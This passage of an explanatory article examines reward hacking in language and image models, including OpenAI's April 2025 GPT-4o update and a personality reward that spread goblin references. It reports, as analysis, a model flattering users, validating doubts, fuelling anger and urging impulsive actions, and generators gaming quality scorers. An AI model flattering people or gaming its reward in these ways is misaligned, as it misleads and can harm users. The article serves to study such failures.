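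Huang and colleagues' remedy gives the reward model access to the language model's internal activity and updates a small part of the reward model throughout training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%. The gain does not show whether the method would stop the apologies. The updates treat the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, without new human judgements. If an apology scores highest, the update reinforces that ranking, unless the internal activity has already changed the scores enough to correct it.

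Reward hacking also occurs in image generators. Liu, He and Li (2026) survey more than 200 papers on one family of reinforcement learning methods for images, video and sound in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*. They describe reward hacking as raising the score while the picture looks worse to people, and think visual reward models are especially prone to it. The garish colours and unnatural noise that FLUX.1-dev produced under a fixed quality scorer fit this description.

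The survey treats loss of variety as a separate problem. A generator might produce the same attractive picture repeatedly, much as the accompaniment model repeated its chords, and a scorer that rates each picture separately would not detect this. Scorers that don't take the prompt as input, like the DINOv3b discriminator, may also reward good-looking pictures of the wrong thing. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) documents four cases of reward hacking in generated robot videos, with the scores that different types of reward gave them.

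### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI wanted a helpful assistant with a more intuitive personality. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking human approval in ways that can exploit quirks in the people judging the answers.

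The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which until then had limited sycophancy. Adding a reward can weaken the primary reward's influence even if the primary reward itself stays the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The primary reward alone favours the candid answer, but the flattering answer earns more in total if feedback has more than half the primary reward's weight.

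The signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, not a discriminator, though OpenAI did not explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In comments collected in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considered the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

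OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Results on its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. Users in a trial limited to a small share of users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model that had learned to win approval could therefore do well in both training and the trial.

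The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem from user feedback and internal monitoring, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

The case shows that an added reward can pass a company's checks and still coincide with a harmful change in a widely used product. It doesn't establish how much of that change the reward caused, because the update also altered how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part", and restoring the old version undid all of them at once. To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have had to train another version with every change except that reward.

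### A personality reward that spread

A case from a year later gives better evidence about the effect of a single reward. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage its playful style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the models began often mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers.

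After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar. A safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning creatures such as goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. The check found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. After GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

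OpenAI then compared answers to the same training problems with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to favour the answers with creatures. This comparison links the words directly to one reward signal, a link OpenAI never established for the sycophancy update. OpenAI did not say whether the signal was a discriminator, another learned scorer or a written rule. It was a style reward, and the creature words acted as a spurious feature, common in playful answers but not what the designers wanted.

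The habit also spread beyond the setting where the reward applied. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks the model carried the style over, and that reusing its answers as training examples then reinforced the habit. The training examples for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins many times. The evidence that reusing answers reinforced the habit is less direct, because OpenAI did not report training a model on the same data without those examples.

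If OpenAI is right, removing a faulty reward may not remove the behaviour it produced, because the behaviour can remain in the next model's training data. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed that it mentioned goblins often as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the goblin references in that model.
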